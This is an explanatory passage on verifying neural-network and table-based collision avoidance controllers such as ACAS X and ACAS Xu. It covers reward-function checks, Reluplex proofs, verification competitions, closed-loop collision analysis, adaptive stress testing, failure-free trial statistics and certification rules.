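1. The reward or cost function ranks outcomes correctly in every state.
2. The policy gives an acceptable output for every input.
3. The closed loop of controller and aircraft stays safe over time.
4. The stated range includes everything that will occur in use.

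Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. Even if outcomes are ranked perfectly, a neural network may not have learned to act on that ranking, and a proof about every input in a stated range does not apply to inputs outside it.

### Checking a cost function completely

A designer can often check an entire reward function because it is only a few lines long, whereas a policy may have thousands of adjustable numbers. The 2011 reward function depends on whether a near mid-air collision occurs, which of seven advisories is in force (counting "clear of conflict" as one) and which advisory comes next. That makes at most 2 × 7 × 7 = 98 cases, few enough for a person to read through.

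Checking whole encounters takes a proof, though a short one. Suppose the designer wants every encounter with a near mid-air collision to cost more than every encounter without one. With 40 decisions and seven advisories there are up to $7^{40}$ sequences, or about 6 × 10³³. Nobody could try them all, but without a near-collision no decision costs more than 0.01, so the total is at most

$$40 \times 0.01 = 0.4$$

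With a near-collision, the small rewards can reduce the total by at most 40 × 0.0001, so it is at least

$$1 - 0.004 = 0.996$$

The ranking is therefore right for every possible sequence, but the proof depends on the length of the encounter. Over 100 decisions, constant reversals without a near-collision could incur a total penalty of 1.00, while an encounter with a near-collision could incur a total penalty as low as 0.99.

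The optimiser also applies these costs to uncertain outcomes. An alert followed by ten reversals costs 0.11, so it ranks as better than a 12% chance of a near-collision. Designers can calculate this trade-off, but only pilots and safety officials can judge whether it is acceptable. Pilots object partly because they may get confused and stop following the advisories, and the cost function can't reflect that danger unless the model includes it.

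### Counting the inputs

Checking every output of a policy is harder. A controller with five inputs, each taking 100 values, has $100^5$, or 10 billion, input combinations. A computer that checks a million combinations per second would finish in just under three hours.

The tokamak controller at TCV reads 92 measurements. With ten possible values for each, there are $10^{92}$ combinations, and checking a million per second would take $10^{86}$ seconds. The universe is about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old. Even with only a low and a high value for each measurement, the test would take about 157 trillion years. Adishchev and colleagues' plasma test covered 1,024 scenarios, which is very few compared with either number of combinations.

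Even the three-hour test leaves gaps between its points. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, handles distances up to 60,760 feet. A hundred evenly spaced values would be about 614 feet apart. An intruder could therefore be close enough for a near mid-air collision (within 500 feet) and still be hundreds of feet from the nearest tested distance.

If the designer can bound how fast the controller's output changes, tests at separate points can also cover the inputs between them. Suppose the controller scores each advisory, and the margin between the best score and the next best can change by at most 0.02 per foot of distance. Every distance is within 307 feet of a tested one, so the margin can differ from a tested value by at most 0.02 × 307 = 6.14. If the margin exceeds 6.14 at every tested distance, the best advisory can't change in between. With five inputs, the designer needs a bound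 that covers all of them together, and halving the spacing of every input multiplies the number of tests by 32.

Another solution is to have the controller round its inputs to the grid. The test then covers every input the network can receive, and this approach works for any kind of network. The rounded controller behaves slightly differently from the original, so the result applies to the original only approximately.

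### How Reluplex proves a property

ACAS Xu originally needed a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is large for certified aircraft electronics. Researchers replaced it with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the intruder's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

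In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of these networks for every input in continuous ranges. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 nodes in all. The nodes are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

A three-node example shows why such networks suit a proof. Take

$$y = 1 - 15\,\text{ReLU}(x-0.4) + 30\,\text{ReLU}(x-0.5) - 15\,\text{ReLU}(x-0.6)$$

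and suppose that $y$ must stay positive for every $x$ from 0 to 1. At 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, $y$ equals 1, so a grid test passes six times out of six. A proof instead considers which nodes are active. Between 0.4 and 0.5 only the first one is, so the formula reduces to $y = 1 - 15(x - 0.4)$, a straight line that falls to −0.5 at $x = 0.5$. The requirement fails, and the method has found the input that breaks it.

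For a fixed set of active nodes, the network is linear, and the simplex method, a standard technique for linear problems, can search for a violation. But 300 nodes have $2^{300}$ possible combinations of active and inactive states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids checking most of them. It temporarily allows nodes to violate the ReLU rule, repairs them one at a time, and considers the active and inactive cases separately only if a node needs repeated repairs. As it narrows the possible values, many nodes turn out to be always active or always inactive. Katz and colleagues often found that considering both cases for about a tenth of the nodes was enough to determine the rest.

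They tested ten requirements:

| Requirement | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | proved for 41, timed out on 4 |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved |
| Intruder close ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved |
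| Four requirements, each for one region | 1 each | proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated |

In the last row, the network disagreed with the original table for an input. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. Reviewers accepted the 35 violations in the second row, which arose because the networks tend to repeat the previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. The reviewers may well be right, but someone outside the project should approve such a change to the requirement, as with the relaxed limits in the chiller trials.

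Most of the proofs cover small regions of the input range. The requirement for an approaching intruder applies at distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, with the intruder flying almost directly towards the aircraft and both speeds near their maximum. This region is important, but it is only about one 40-millionth of the input range. The ban on strong turns was the only requirement that covered all distances, directions, headings and speeds, and Reluplex could not determine whether it held.

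### What verification tools can handle now

Newer tools mostly calculate bounds and divide the problem when the bounds are too loose. In the three-node example, adding up the extreme values of each term for $x$ between 0 and 1 shows only that $y$ lies between −14 and 16, which is too wide a range to prove the property. But for $x$ between 0 and 0.4, all three nodes give zero, so $y$ is exactly 1 and that part is proved. The tool then divides the rest. Graphics processors can calculate bounds for many parts at once.

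Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition's standard formats and equal-cost hardware. Teams had to choose their tools' settings before they saw the final tests. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 tools, which earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each wrong one. α,β-CROWN, which uses the bounding approach, came first.

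The 2026 problems included the ACAS Xu networks and image classifiers such as VGG16, which has about 138 million adjustable numbers. These sizes can mislead an engineer who wants full coverage, because a typical image problem is to check whether small changes to one picture can alter the network's answer. The tool covers a tiny region around that picture, not every possible picture. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

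Because computers round numbers, a mathematical proof about a network may not hold exactly for the program that runs it. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly missed the stated limits, so one tool's proof of a property and another's refutation could both count as correct. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to meet its limits exactly. If the output misses its limit by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns points, but the organisers don't use its answer to penalise a tool that proved the property. For aircraft equipment, an engineer could require a safety margin larger than any plausible rounding error.

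### From single advisories to whole encounters

A sequence of advisories can end in a collision even if each one passes a test on its own. Suppose an intruder is straight ahead, and turning strongly left or strongly right would avoid it equally well. If the controller alternates between left and right every second, at 3 degrees per second, the aircraft returns to its original heading every two seconds and flies almost straight at the intruder.

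Bak and Tran checked the closed loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). They made assumptions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, instant obedience to advisories, a constant speed for each aircraft and an intruder that never turns. They rounded the system's state to a grid and worked backwards from every possible collision. For each one, they calculated which states could have come a second earlier, then ran the networks on those states to check for the advisory that would have led to the collision.

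Bak and Tran repeated this until either no earlier state remained, so the collision was impossible, or they reached a starting point more than 60,760 feet away, so it was possible. When the rounded system allowed a collision, they made the grid finer until they found a collision that the original networks also allowed. Even under these favourable assumptions, the early prototype's networks allowed collisions. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, they could prove the rounded system safe.

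Bak and Tran's proof checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft at the top speeds in the range approach each other at 2,400 feet per second, so they can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in 0.42 seconds, between two checks. This gap weakens the proof of safety but doesn't affect the collisions they found. They note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

The networks came from an early prototype, so these collisions are not evidence against the ACAS X tables. They do show that Reluplex's proofs, though valid, covered properties narrower than collision avoidance.

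### Searching for likely failures

When a system is too complex for a proof, engineers can search for failures in simulation. Older stress tests for TCAS used recorded pairs of flight paths, which engineers altered to create difficult encounters. In 2015, Ritchie Lee and colleagues introduced adaptive stress testing, a more flexible method, for ACAS X. In this method, a second program controls everything the collision avoidance system does not, such as the intruder's movements and the sensor errors, and searches for ways to cause a near mid-air collision.

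A program that only wanted a collision would choose absurd manoeuvres, so the method also rewards it for choosing likely ones. If $p(x_t)$ is the probability density of the disturbance $x_t$ at step $t$, the program maximises

$$\sum_t \ln p(x_t) - \text{penalty for ending without a near-collision}$$

The penalty grows with the miss distance between the aircraft, which guides the search toward collisions. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so with a large enough penalty, the highest-scoring result is the most likely failure.

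In Kochenderfer's model, for example, an aircraft's random vertical acceleration has a standard deviation of 3 ft/s². Suppose an intruder can cause a near-collision either with one acceleration of 12 ft/s² or with three of 6 ft/s². Leaving out the terms that both paths share, the single acceleration of four standard deviations scores $-4^2/2 = -8$, and the three of two standard deviations score $3 \times (-2^2/2) = -6$. The second path is about seven times as likely ($e^2$), so the search ranks it higher and engineers should probably fix it first.

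The tester's reward can also be flawed. An ordinary flight with no disturbances scores 0 before the penalty, so if the penalty for a miss were less than 6, the program would score highest by introducing no disturbances. The search's results also depend on the assumed probabilities. If real pilots make sudden manoeuvres more often than the model predicts, the search will rank dangerous failures involving such manoeuvres too low.

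The scenario generators that Abouelazm and colleagues propose would do a similar job for driving rewards. In either field, a search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists, because the program may have become stuck on unpromising paths or stopped too soon.

### What failure-free trials can show

Trials that end without a failure put a limit on the failure rate. If each trial fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the results leave plausible at 95% confidence:

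$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A thousand failure-free trials therefore show a failure rate below about 0.3%. This calculation does not depend on the number of inputs, so it is the same for a controller with 92 inputs as for one with five.

Rare failures still require enormous numbers of trials. RAND, a research organisation, applied this calculation to self-driving cars in 2016. Americans suffered about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so showing that a car was at least as safe would take

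$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. The count also applies only to the version that drove those miles. After a software update, engineers have to argue that the earlier miles still count or begin again.

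For mid-air collisions, Kuchar and Drumm's figure implies that about 300 million collision-free flight hours are needed. MGHPCC reports billions of virtual flight hours for ACAS X. That would be more than enough if the simulator reproduced real flights exactly, but simulated hours only put an upper bound on the failure rate in the simulator. The ACAS X team used their computing time better by simulating encounters between aircraft that were already close, instead of hours of flight with no other aircraft nearby. This method required a reliable estimate of how often each kind of encounter happens.

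### Situations outside the model

Every method so far assumes that someone has specified the right input range. In Bak and Tran's study, the range came from the networks' training and included distances up to 60,760 feet and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second. A proof over that range would not cover a faster intruder. The study also assumes that the intruder flies straight, which excludes events far more common than an intruder exceeding that speed.

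The ACAS X team left approaches to parallel runways out of its model because, although aircraft deliberately fly close together in them, they carry little risk unless someone makes a mistake. In tests, Kochenderfer and colleagues found that ACAS X issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS during these approaches, an increase of more than a third. The team then developed a separate table for these approaches.

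Normal traffic also varies by country. About half of the recorded TCAS alerts in the US came from encounters in which one aircraft, relying on sight, passed another with a planned vertical separation of 500 feet. Other countries rarely use this procedure. Penalties tuned to suppress these alerts may bring little benefit elsewhere, so engineers need to repeat the tests with local traffic.

No proof can show that a list of situations is complete, but engineers can make the controller detect inputs outside its tested range and hand over to a simpler system. Detection is easy when a speed exceeds 1,200 feet per second, but much harder when ordinary values combine in an unusual way or a pilot ignores an advisory.

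### What authorities ask for

Aviation authorities mainly judge collision avoidance systems by measured performance. The International Civil Aviation Organization's standards define the risk ratio and provide models of sensor noise and pilot response. RTCA in the US and EUROCAE in Europe write the detailed requirements that guide certification. RTCA published its standard for the airliner version of ACAS X in 2018 and for ACAS Xu in 2020.

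The table makes certification easier because authorities can standardise it and give every manufacturer the same copy, which leaves very little code to write. Kochenderfer suggests that manufacturers then verify their equipment against test encounters, as they already do with TCAS. These tests check whether a manufacturer has copied the logic correctly, but the safety of the logic itself depends on the earlier tuning and simulation.

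In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to define the conditions in which the system will operate, called the operational design domain, and to show that their data represent those conditions. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in use, as Phaidra's cooling agents did.

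Automotive engineers commonly follow two international safety standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, and SOTIF covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a camera can't see through fog. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that neither standard defines safety in a form usable in a reward function.

The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to show that a vehicle is free of unreasonable risk in its operational design domain. The rules give an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the 3/n rule, showing that a vehicle meets this limit through driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death. Manufacturers therefore combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and must report safety incidents after the vehicle enters service.

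Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires safety principles under which automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a much higher standard than the average safety of all drivers, which includes drunk drivers, but officials still have to decide which measurements would show that a vehicle meets it.
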